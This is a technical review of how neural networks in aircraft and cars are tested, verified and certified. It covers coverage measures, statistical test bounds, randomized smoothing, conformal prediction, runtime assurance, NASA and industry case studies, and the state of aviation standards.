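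Most of this evidence counts only adversarial inputs as faults, which is a weakness because a product is more likely to fail on an ordinary image. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) starts instead from images that networks misclassified, groups similar mistakes into clusters and treats each cluster as one fault. To check this, the researchers retrained two networks on most of the mistakes in one cluster at a time. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose from zero to between 67 and 69 per cent on average, compared with 28 to 30 per cent on other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to be separate faults.

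They then drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and counted the faults each set exposed. Across four of the networks, only two of 20 correlations between neuron coverage and faults were statistically significant. A measure of how much the images differ from one another did better, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39 on the same networks. These correlations are weak but consistent, and computing the measure doesn't require access to the tested network's neurons.

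Some results favour coverage. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests fail more often when they cover more of a network's "critical pathways". This measure follows selected routes through the network instead of counting all neurons equally, so the result doesn't show that the original neuron coverage measure works.

The latest studies have not changed this assessment much. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a leading successor to earlier coverage measures, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce coverage. NLC's developers deal with this by ignoring any test that lowers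 the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues add that nobody has a comprehensive benchmark of real network faults, which limits the evidence both for and against coverage.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage measures on several transformer language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures mostly responded to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more adversarial inputs (a gain of 4.56 per cent according to the abstract, but 3.35 per cent according to the introduction). The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, doing so in 26 of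 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another.

The software is also awkward to use. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) describe the existing tools as separate research prototypes, some with broken packages and some with no public code. They cite interviews in which industrial engineers found the tools hard to adopt. Their own tool, ADEPT, runs the main measures with one command and saves intermediate results for reuse, but the measures that look inside the network work only with Keras models.

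Better packaging would bring the neuron coverage tools to level 4 or 5, but the idea behind them is less mature. Level 3 requires experiments that support a technique's predictions, and the main prediction of neuron coverage, that tests with higher coverage find more faults, has mostly failed. Neuron coverage is therefore at about level 2 as a measure of how well a team has tested a network. It may still help a team choose a varied set of images to label.

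### How many failure-free tests are enough?

Statistics gives a better stopping rule, provided the tests are a random sample. Suppose the network fails on a share p of the situations it meets in use. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The team wants this probability to be no more than a small number a, so that a network as bad as p would be unlikely to get through. Setting (1 − p)^n = a and taking logarithms gives

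n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p).

If n tests pass without a failure, and n is at least ln(a)/ln(1 − p), the team can claim with confidence 1 − a that the failure rate is below p. For 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(a) is about −2.996. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the team needs 2.996/0.0010005, or about 3,000 tests. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the team needs about 3/p tests for 95 per cent confidence.

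The same formula shows the limits of testing. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If each hour counts as one test, a project would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show that it meets this target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, and it applies unchanged to neural networks.

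A team that sees one failure and keeps the network needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. If the team retrains the network to fix the fault, it should start counting again from zero with new tests.

The formula works only if the test conditions occur in the same proportions as in actual use. Suppose 2 per cent of driving takes place in fog and the network always fails in fog. If a team tests only on clear days, the network can pass 3,000 tests, or 3 million, while its true failure rate is one in 50. A random sample of 3,000 drives would have included about 60 in fog. The tests must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive video frames cover only 100 seconds of driving, which is closer to one test than to 3,000.

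For the same reason, tests chosen because they seemed likely to expose faults don't count towards n. Adversarial inputs help a team improve the network, but the failure rate among them does not estimate the failure rate on the road. Simulated tests count only as far as the simulator accurately reproduces the mix of situations and the network's reactions.

The arithmetic behind statistical bounds has been in use for decades and is mature. How ready the method is for a given project depends on how well the team can sample the conditions the network will meet in use. A team using a factory camera under fixed lighting can take images at random from the production line. A car maker has to estimate how often its customers will meet fog, roadworks and animals on the road, and those frequencies may change by next year.

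### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a local robustness guarantee for networks that are too large for formal verifiers. It uses inputs that a team can sample perfectly because the team generates the randomness itself.

The method replaces the network f with a smoothed version g. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. If f returns "stop" on a share q of the noisy copies, and q is more than half, then g keeps the label "stop" for every image within a distance

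R = σ Φ⁻¹(q).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the normal bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

This is because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The worst case is a network whose "stop" region ends in a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Moving the cloud by a distance d then reduces the share of "stop" answers from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ), which stays above half as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(q). The argument does not depend on the number of layers or unstable ReLUs, so it applies to networks of any size.

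The program can't compute q exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from samples. When every sample agrees, the earlier failure-free formula gives this limit. If 100,000 noisy copies all come out as "stop", then at 99.9 per cent confidence the share of other answers is below 0.00007, so q is at least 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established this formula in 2019 and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For a distance of 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, they certified 49 per cent of the test images as both correctly classified and robust. That distance allows one colour value to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a typical input to change by a third of a brightness step each.

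The guarantee assumes that the noise has the stated distribution and that the product runs g, not f. A good random number generator can ensure the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car, and using fewer copies saves time but gives a smaller R. The noise also reduces accuracy, as certified training does. Smoothing is at about level 4. It works on large networks in the laboratory, but it proves only that an answer is stable.

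### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets the network return a set of labels instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability.

The team needs labelled calibration examples not used in training. For each one, it computes a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true label. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 95 per cent, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new image, the system returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold. A clear photograph might get the set {cyclist}, and a blurred one {cyclist, pedestrian}.

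If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the first 950, in which case the set contains the true label. This proof holds for any network, but a bad network produces sets too large to be useful.

The assumption is exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration examples and the new one together would not change their joint probabilities. It fails when the camera ages, the weather changes or the product is sold in another country. Even when it holds, the 95 per cent is an average. If 90 per cent of driving is by day, the sets could contain the right label 99 per cent of the time then and only 60 per cent at night, and the average would still be about 95. A team can calibrate day and night separately,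 but it must know in advance which divisions matter.

Conformal prediction cannot practically guarantee very low error rates either. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a billion without returning every label each time, the team would need about a billion calibration examples. The technique is at about level 5. It is cheap, free libraries exist, and it suits tasks where a person can decide when the set of possible labels is large. It is less useful when a system must act immediately, such as a car that has to brake.

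### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The failure-free count and conformal prediction give statistical guarantees about real-world inputs, but these guarantees fail when inputs stop resembling the ones the team sampled. A project can try to notice when this happens, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the network's highest probability is low. It can miss an image that resembles nothing in the training set, because the network may label that image with high confidence. Far enough from the training data in any direction, a ReLU network becomes a single linear formula, so its scores usually keep growing with distance and the softmax turns them into near certainty.

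Better detectors record the values in one of the network's layers for the training data, then measure how far a new input's values lie from them. Software testers use almost the same calculation, called surprise adequacy, to pick unusual test inputs. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) points out that the coverage measure based on it has been studied only with adversarial data, which a product rarely receives.

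Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe another approach, which groups nearby training examples that share a label, then uses a formal verifier to find a radius around each group's centre within which the network always gives that label. These regions could serve as runtime guards. The verifier has already proved the network's answer for any new input inside a region, and the system would treat the answer for any other input as suspect. This is practical for a few physical inputs but not for photographs, because nearly every new photograph would fall outside the regions.

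Every detector sometimes rejects familiar inputs and sometimes accepts unfamiliar ones, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. In 2024 Kai Xu and colleagues published results for a detector called SCALE on an ImageNet benchmark. It accepted about 17 per cent of clearly different images, such as textures and unfamiliar plants, and about 60 per cent of new images showing objects similar to the known classes.

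The false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar inputs are also a problem. A camera that takes 30 images a second would produce 90 of them a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the number but delays the response to a real one.

No test can fully measure the miss rate, because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up, and the team has no sample of those. The 17 and 60 per cent apply only to the benchmark's images. Detecting unfamiliar images is also an imperfect way to find errors, since networks often label strange images correctly and make mistakes on ordinary ones. Detection is at about level 4 for cameras. It is useful for choosing which images to send back for labelling, where missing an image does little harm, but it is not enough on its own to support a safety argument.

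### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance checks whether a network's command is still safe to carry out, rather than whether the network is likely to be right. Lui Sha described an early form, the Simplex architecture, for complex software in general. A runtime assurance system adds three trusted parts to the network: a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. The backup is simpler than the network and usually performs worse, but engineers know how to show that it is safe.

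The switching rule uses the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. At each check, the monitor computes which states the system could reach under the network's command before the next chance to intervene. If all of them are in the set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the system safe.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup brakes to a stop. Let v be the car's speed, a the hardest acceleration the network can command, b the braking the car can count on, e the largest error in the measured distance, and T the longest delay between a check and the brakes taking effect. The network may keep control only while the measured distance exceeds

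vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) + e.

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay if the network accelerates as hard as it can. The third is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres a second, with a = 2, b = 5, a delay of 0.4 seconds and an error of up to 2 metres, the limit is about 53 metres, so switching only when a collision is obviously near would be too late.

The safety argument is by induction. The car starts in a state from which the backup can stop it, and the rule prevents the network from taking it out of those states, so the backup can always stop it. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, size or training, so the car would avoid the obstacle even if the network output random numbers.

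Runtime assurance is easier to defend than a proof about the network. The property uses metres and seconds, so an engineer can check it directly against the requirement. The monitor and the backup are short conventional programs, which project teams already know how to review and test. The argument also still holds after the network is retrained, unlike a formal proof. Runtime assurance around a neural network is at about level 6, since projects have already tried it on real aircraft.

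The guarantee depends on the numbers in the rule. On a wet road, b might be 3 instead of 5, and the limit should then be 82 metres. A car that switched at 53 metres could still be travelling at about 13 metres a second when it reached the obstacle. Choosing b for the worst road avoids this but makes the backup brake unnecessarily, and repeated braking is a hazard to the car behind. The rule also needs a separate, stricter condition for giving control back, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

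Some systems have no safe backup. A car can usually stop, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be worse than carrying on. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup has to be able to fly it, and close to the ground there may be no time to recover. A human is a poor backup for anything urgent, because someone who has not been paying attention may need several seconds to understand the situation, and at 20 metres a second, each second adds 20 metres to the limit.

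Runtime assurance is hardest to apply to a perception network. The rule above needs a trustworthy distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the camera network and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no obstacle to measure and never switches. The project then needs another sensor, such as radar, that can detect the pedestrian without the network. If no other sensor can do that reliably, the car's safety still depends on the network, even with runtime assurance.

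## What happened when real projects tried to verify a neural network?

By 2002 NASA had flown a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System, a project that aimed to let pilots land damaged aircraft. A jammed rudder or broken elevator changes how an aircraft responds to its controls, and the project's networks gave the flight control software numbers describing that response. The test aircraft imitated wing damage by moving its canards, extra control surfaces that changed the airflow over the wing (Nelson, 2004, *Survey of Software Assurance Techniques for Highly Reliable Systems*).

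The first version had two networks. One was trained on the ground to model the undamaged aircraft, and its weights stayed fixed in flight. Its inputs were the aircraft's speed and altitude, the angles at which the aircraft met the air, and the positions of its control surfaces. It was made up of small networks with three to five inputs each, and together they output 26 coefficients describing how the forces on the aircraft change with those inputs. The other network, called a Dynamic Cell Structure, kept learning in flight. It received the first network's coefficients along with estimates computed from sensor readings.

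### Why the fixed network was easier to check

Mackall and colleagues, who wrote NASA's 2002 guide with this project in mind, considered the pre-trained network easier to verify because engineers could compute its expected output within a known error. Its weights did not change, so ground test results still applied in flight. NASA also had a detailed simulation of the aircraft that gave engineers the correct coefficient for any flight condition they wanted to test.

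Neither advantage applies to a network that learns in flight. Its weights depend on all the sensor data it has received so far, so nobody can list the expected outputs in advance. For such networks, Mackall and colleagues suggested comparing different versions of the software, plotting the outputs for engineers to inspect, and checking the whole boundary between the regions into which the network divides its inputs. They did not attempt a complete method for verifying these networks.

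The project also planned a Lyapunov stability proof for the learning process. The proof needs a function V that is zero at the point where learning should settle, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For example, if each step halves the remaining error e, then V = e² falls to a quarter of its value each time, so the error shrinks towards zero. The proof holds only if the real learning process follows its equations, which sensor noise or a sudden failure might prevent.

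### The checks on the F-15

Mackall and colleagues started with the training data, which had to cover the whole range of conditions the network would meet. As a rule of thumb, they estimated the number of training examples needed by dividing the number of weights by the allowed error, so an error of 1 per cent requires 100 examples per weight. Engineers also had to confirm that loading the weights into the aircraft's computer did not change them.

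The sample specification allowed a maximum error of about 15 per cent of each coefficient's range and a typical (root mean square) error of about 5 per cent. The network had to run about 40 times a second on the aircraft's processor. Mackall and colleagues recommended setting the maximum error by finding out how far the flight control settings could vary before the aircraft became unstable or hard to fly. Those settings change quickly near the speed of sound, so the network had to be more accurate there.

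The project tested the network at points between its training points. In the published sample, one of the angles is 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees in training and 3.5 and 6.25 degrees in testing. The expected output at 3.5 degrees is 0.00065, the average of the training values on either side (0.000371 and 0.00093), and the other test values follow the same pattern. These tests could therefore show that the network's output changed smoothly between known points, but not whether the real aircraft behaved the same way.

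Other checks covered more ordinary mistakes, such as leaving inputs on very different scales. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error can round to zero even though the network has learned badly. Engineers also had to simulate the failure of every input, measure timing under the heaviest load, and test the code in separate modules. They tested first on ordinary workstations, then on simulators containing real flight hardware, and finally on the aircraft.

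The project's software also replaced any input outside the network's training range with the nearest value inside it. At Mach 1.8, for example, the network would have received Mach 1.6. This keeps the network within the conditions engineers tested, but the network then returns coefficients for a flight condition different from the actual one, without warning.

The training range covered altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6, but not the landing configuration. NASA then flew the network in a smaller part of that range. Some of the small networks had large errors or grew too big at certain angles of attack, so the developers narrowed the range to avoid these problems. Mackall and colleagues say that no data exists on which networks have the narrower range. Anyone who wanted to reuse the network would have had to work out again which ones did.

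### Approval to fly

NASA flew the pre-trained network as Class B software. Nelson explains that a Class A failure could kill the crew, while a Class B failure might ruin a research flight but the pilot could still fly and land safely. The sample specification for the F-15 network contained only some of the information that Class A would have required.

The software had to pass a review by the project's team and another by engineers who had not worked on it. A flight safety board then decided whether it could fly. NASA also built new test tools for the adaptive networks. One tool estimated how much engineers could trust the network's output at a given moment, another tested the learning algorithm's sensitivity to noise, and a third generated test cases and reran old ones automatically. Nelson gave two of these tools a mid-level readiness rating.

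Early verification work found a bug that the developers and test engineers had missed in the second version of the software. The team found another error, a division by zero, only after connecting real flight hardware, because none of the earlier simulations had revealed it. Fixing it that late took extra time and money. The error had nothing to do with learning or weights, so even a perfect proof about the network might well not have revealed it.

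Ordinary testing of a small, fixed network rates about level 7 on NASA's readiness scale, because a working prototype flew in its real environment on the F-15. That rating applies only to the limited range of flight conditions flown and to a task with a reliable simulation to test against.

### What NASA thought of stronger techniques

NASA was also considering formal methods, mainly for a different kind of AI software that diagnoses faults by reasoning from a model of a machine. In *Survey of NASA V&V Processes/Methods*, Pecheur and Nelson (2002) studied this software for a planned successor to the Space Shuttle. They found that NASA had used it mostly on experimental missions, because it was hard to verify to the agency's standards.

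A companion report, Pecheur and Nelson's *New V&V Tools for Diagnostic Modeling Environment (DME)* (2002), gives three reasons. The people who approved software expected it to be completely predictable. NASA's guidelines allowed new techniques but did not name any for autonomous systems. The software could behave in so many ways that ordinary tests covered only a small share of them. All three apply equally to neural networks.

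The best evidence on cost comes from Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space One probe for part of its flight in May 1999. Remote Agent was not a neural network. In 1997 NASA researchers used a model checker called Spin to check the core of its executive, the part that carries out plans. A model checker explores every state a program can reach, or as many as it can handle. Spin found five bugs in how parallel tasks interacted, and Remote Agent's developers considered four of them important.

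Nelson and Pecheur report in *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle* that translating part of Remote Agent's executive by hand into a model small enough for Spin took about 1.5 work-months, while checking it took less than a week. When Remote Agent later ran in space, two of its tasks blocked each other and it stopped making progress. The researchers found the fault over a weekend with another model checker. Spin had found the same kind of bug two years earlier, in 1997, but that check had covered only a different part of the executive.

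NASA's researchers responded by writing a converter that automated the translation for the diagnosis software. It let engineers check models with up to 10^55 states in minutes, and the researchers later added a graphical interface so that projects would not have to hire specialists. They recommended model checking, static analysis (examining code without running it) and runtime monitoring in addition to testing. They did not recommend theorem proving, in which a specialist guides a computer through a mathematical proof, because it took too much effort and expertise and did not suit such large systems.

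This matched the general view at the time. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002) wrote in *Cost Effective Use of Formal Methods in Verification and Validation* that formal methods were widely recognised as expensive and largely confined to high-risk areas such as security and safety. NASA also ran a controlled experiment to find out how mature verification tools were, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. The researchers planted errors in a prototype rover's software and compared how well static analysis, runtime analysis, model checking and ordinary testing found them.

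The choice of technique was even less settled for neural networks. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) considered ordinary testing adequate for most networks but not for complex safety-critical ones. Several experimental approaches were emerging, but none had become dominant.

In a 2004 survey of aerospace, defence, nuclear power, medical devices and transport, Nelson concluded that no industry recommended artificial intelligence software. She acknowledged the successful flights of Deep Space One and the F-15. Her evidence came mostly from industry standards and a few projects, and she did not claim it was complete. Still, a project manager who wanted to use a neural network in 2004 would have had little official support.

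### Taxiing with a camera

Neural networks that process camera images were harder to verify than those used for the F-15's coefficients. DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked on this problem in its Assured Autonomy programme. One of the programme's test cases was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller uses these two numbers to steer.

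In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues searched for failures of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They defined a range of conditions, including the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. Their software, VerifAI, chose conditions from this range, ran the simulation and measured how closely the aircraft followed the line. In some conditions the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. The researchers grouped the failures, confirmed their causes with further tests and used the results to retrain the network. The retrained network avoided several of the failures and steered better overall.

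This search is about level 5, since it used an industrial system in a realistic simulation.

Darren Cofer and colleagues used runtime assurance for the same task, aircraft taxiing. They combined the neural network with independent monitors and trusted components that could intervene. In their demonstration, the system stayed safe even when the network was faulty.

In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford tried to prove that a neural network controller for taxiing aircraft was safe. To avoid defining every possible camera image, they trained a second network to generate what the camera would see from a given position and heading. They joined the two networks, and the combined network took a few numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels, so existing closed-loop tools could analyse it. Using these tools, they proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its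 centre.

The proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network never generates a wet runway with reflections, the proof does not cover one. Katz and colleagues tested how well the generated images represented real ones, but did not prove it. This approach is at about level 4 because its parts work together, but its most doubtful assumption is still supported only by sampling.

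### A rear-view mirror that outgrew the verifiers

A European automotive case had problems before anyone could attempt a proof. It was one of 15 industrial test cases in AIDOaRt, a three-year research project that began in 2021 and involved 32 organisations. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022) describes the case, which was supplied by Abinsula, an Italian technology company that wanted to replace a car's rear-view mirror with cameras and a screen.

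The design used four cameras, each producing up to 60 images a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Neural networks would recognise objects behind the car and warn the driver. Because the system would take over some of the recognition that drivers do themselves, the team considered formal verification necessary.

Eramo and colleagues first chose a network that suited the task: YOLO, a fast and popular object detector. They then looked at the verifiers, starting with alpha-beta-CROWN, which had won the 2021 competition. The latest version of YOLO had 109 convolutional layers, while the competition's networks had at most 11. They concluded that the available tools were far from able to handle YOLO.

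The conclusion was probably right, although counting layers is a crude way to judge this. One colour image from these cameras contains about 6.2 million values, far more than the cut-down YOLO network in the 2026 competition took as input.

Eramo and colleagues proposed three ways forward but reported no results for any. One was to shrink the network by pruning, which removes parts that contribute little, or by quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely. Pruning can reduce the number of ReLUs, but quantisation alone does not. In either case, the car would have to use the smaller network, since the proof would not apply to the original.

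Another option was to verify only the most important parts of the network. This could find local faults, but someone would still have to show that the whole detector is safe if those parts are. The last option was to extend the verifiers to support networks like YOLO, which is a research project in itself.

Formal verification had reached only about level 2 for this use. The team had a specific application and a plausible plan, but no experiment had shown that the plan worked. The team had also chosen the network before checking what the verifiers could handle. A smaller detector might have been easier to verify, though it might also have missed more vehicles.

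### Predicting when aircraft equipment will wear out

A 2023 study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace used a more suitable network. It estimates how long an aircraft part can keep working before it needs maintenance, known as its remaining useful life. The network takes recent measurements related to the part's condition and outputs a single number.

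Engineers can write useful properties for such a network because the inputs have a physical meaning. A stability property limits how much the prediction may change when the measurements change slightly. A monotonicity property requires that more wear never lead to a longer predicted life. If x and x′ are the same except that x′ shows more wear, then

f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Checking this for every possible pair of inputs requires comparing two copies of the network. A simpler, local version starts from one recorded measurement x, so f(x) is a known number and the verifier only has to show that no worse measurement within the chosen range gives a higher prediction. This takes one copy of the network, but it must be repeated for each recorded measurement and does not cover the gaps between them.

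Collins also released networks for this task as a competition benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues list among the 2025 benchmarks. One entrant, nnenum, ran on a machine without a GPU, so a project could try this kind of verification without expensive hardware.

The EASA and Collins case supports a rating of about level 5. The task and properties are close to those of a real product, but no product depended on the proofs. The study was useful because it let a regulator examine the technique before a company relied on it for approval. The proofs would not replace data on how equipment wears out, since a network can be stable and monotonic and still predict twice the equipment's true life.

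### Airbus and runway detection

Airbus researchers have worked on networks that draw a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Engineers commonly score the result by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Most verifiers can bound the four numbers that define the predicted box, but turning those bounds into a useful bound on the IoU is harder. Suppose the correct box is a square of side 10, and the verifier shows that the predicted box matches it except for the right edge, which may lie between 9 and 11 units from the left edge. The shared area is then between 90 and 100, and the predicted box's area is between 90 and 110.

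The total area equals the predicted area plus the correct area minus the shared area. Plain interval arithmetic puts this total between 90 and 120, which gives a lower bound on IoU of 90/120 = 0.75. The true minimum is 0.9, when the edge is at 9. The bound is too low because the interval method combines the smallest shared area with the largest predicted area, although no single box has both. If the requirement were an IoU of at least 0.8, the method would fail to prove it even though it holds.

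In 2024 Noémie Cohen, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues published a method that finds much tighter bounds on the IoU and works with existing verifiers. They tested it on runway detection and handwritten digits. The method removes one obstacle to verifying object detectors, but the verifier must still produce good bounds on the box itself, which remains difficult for large networks. This work is at about level 4.

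### Which techniques changed a decision?

The cases differ most in what the engineers did with the results.

| Case | Technique | Effect | Readiness shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15, fixed network | Comparison with simulation, then flight tests | Developers narrowed the network's operating range | 7 |
| Remote Agent (not a neural network) | Model checking | Researchers found five bugs | 5 |
| TaxiNet | Search for failures in simulation | Researchers retrained the network | 5 |
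| Aircraft taxiing | Runtime assurance | Engineers added monitors and trusted components | 5 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Proof using generated images | Added evidence | 4 |
| Electronic mirror | Comparison with verifier limits | Team planned a smaller network | 2 |
| Equipment life | Formal proof | Added evidence | 5 |
| Runway detection | Formal proof | Added evidence | 4 |

When a technique led to changes in a neural network or its permitted use, it usually did so by revealing a problem. If a network makes a large error at a particular angle of attack, engineers can rule out flying at that angle, and if a simulated aircraft leaves the runway, they can use that case to retrain the network. A successful proof gives engineers nothing to fix, but it can be useful later, when someone has to decide whether the product is safe enough. None of these formal proofs supported a decision to put a network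 into certified service.

An "unknown" result can be even less helpful, because the team cannot tell whether the problem is in the network or the verifier. In the mirror case, the tools' limits influenced the planned design before anyone had learned anything about the network's safety.

Some projects rejected a technique before trying it. NASA's researchers ruled out theorem proving for their diagnosis software because it would take too much effort, and the AIDOaRt team set aside direct verification of the full YOLO network. Such decisions are common but rarely published. A company that gives up on a verifier has little reason to write a paper about it, and may not want its customers or competitors to know. The published cases therefore probably make verification look more successful than it is.

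Most of these projects also came from research programmes, where trying a new technique was part of the purpose. The participants could spend months on a translator or a benchmark without delaying a product. Apart from Remote Agent, the projects give few figures for the effort required, so they are better evidence that a technique can work than that an ordinary project could spare the effort.

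## What do regulators and standards accept as evidence?

An aircraft maker has to satisfy an aviation authority before a network can go into service, and the authority will compare the evidence with a standard. For conventional airborne software, the American and European authorities both accept DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It assumes that people wrote the software to meet written requirements, but a network gets its weights from training.

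### Why the usual software evidence says little about weights

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement. They test the program against its requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. How much they must do depends on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B every branch as well. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

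Suppose the software must sound a warning if the landing gear is up below 500 feet. A reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 500, and a tester can try values on both sides of it. If the tests never run a branch of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch serves no requirement.

No single line of code implements the ACAS Xu requirement for a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Meeting it depends on thousands of weights that also produce all the network's other advice. Branch testing fails as well, because almost any input runs all of a network's code. In the toy network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x), a single test at x = 0.1 takes both branches of the ReLU routine, since one unit is off and the other is on. That is enough branch coverage even for level A, but the test misses the counterexample at x = 0.95. Bezzecchi,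 Fabre and Cofer make the same point about networks in general in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

The conventional checks are still worth doing. They can show that the code multiplies and adds correctly and that the network weights installed on the aircraft are the ones training produced, but a badly trained network would pass both checks. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from 2021, explains why the existing aviation standards cannot be relied on for AI and what a new one would have to cover.

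### Where the rules stand

As of October 2026, no aviation, automotive or EU rule in force requires a formal proof about a neural network. EASA is the European aviation agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is its American counterpart.

| Document | Status | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024; guidance | One possible kind of evidence |
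| EASA draft rules, NPA 2025-07 | Draft; comments closed March 2026 | Rules build on the concept paper |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (SAE and EUROCAE) | Draft; publication planned for December 2026 | Not among the activities described so far |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024; a strategy, not a rule | Not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published December 2024; voluntary | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, robustness | Published 2023; voluntary | The subject of the standard |
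| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; main duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | Not mentioned |

### EASA's guidance and draft rules

EASA's current guidance is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. These levels describe the human's role and are unrelated to the letters A to E. EASA (2026) defines level 1 as AI that assists people and level 2 as AI that acts in cooperation with them, under their oversight.

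The guidance sets objectives and mostly leaves the choice of technique to the applicant. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant must measure the network's performance on independent data that reflects real operation, and quantify how well that performance carries over to new inputs. The applicant must also test robustness to noise and abnormal situations, and check the datasets for gaps and wrong labels. Finally, the applicant must show that the network has not become worse in the move from the training software to the aircraft's computer, which addresses the gap between the verified model and the code that runs.

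Formal proof could help with several of these objectives, above all robustness, as EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded from the equipment-life network. But EASA is still exploring formal methods as an "acceptable means of compliance", a way of satisfying a rule that the authority has agreed in advance to accept. Until EASA agrees to accept formal methods, a team that offers a proof has to justify the technique as well as the result.

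EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in components at design assurance levels A or B. This excludes the uses where a proof would be most valuable, because testing cannot show that a network meets the failure rates required there.

The draft rules, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act, came out in November 2025 and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said it was due in 2026. EASA has also consulted on a new issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). In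 the meantime, the agency sets special conditions for each application.

### The joint aviation standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

The draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 treats the trained model and the processing of its data as one unit. Engineers write requirements for that unit, manage the data, train the model, and then verify that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet their requirements. The network is then implemented as software, and DO-178C applies to its code as usual, with an extra check that the installed network still performs as the trained one did. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA,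 the first issue is limited to networks that stop learning before deployment and to level C or below. The committee has not agreed on what to require at levels A and B.

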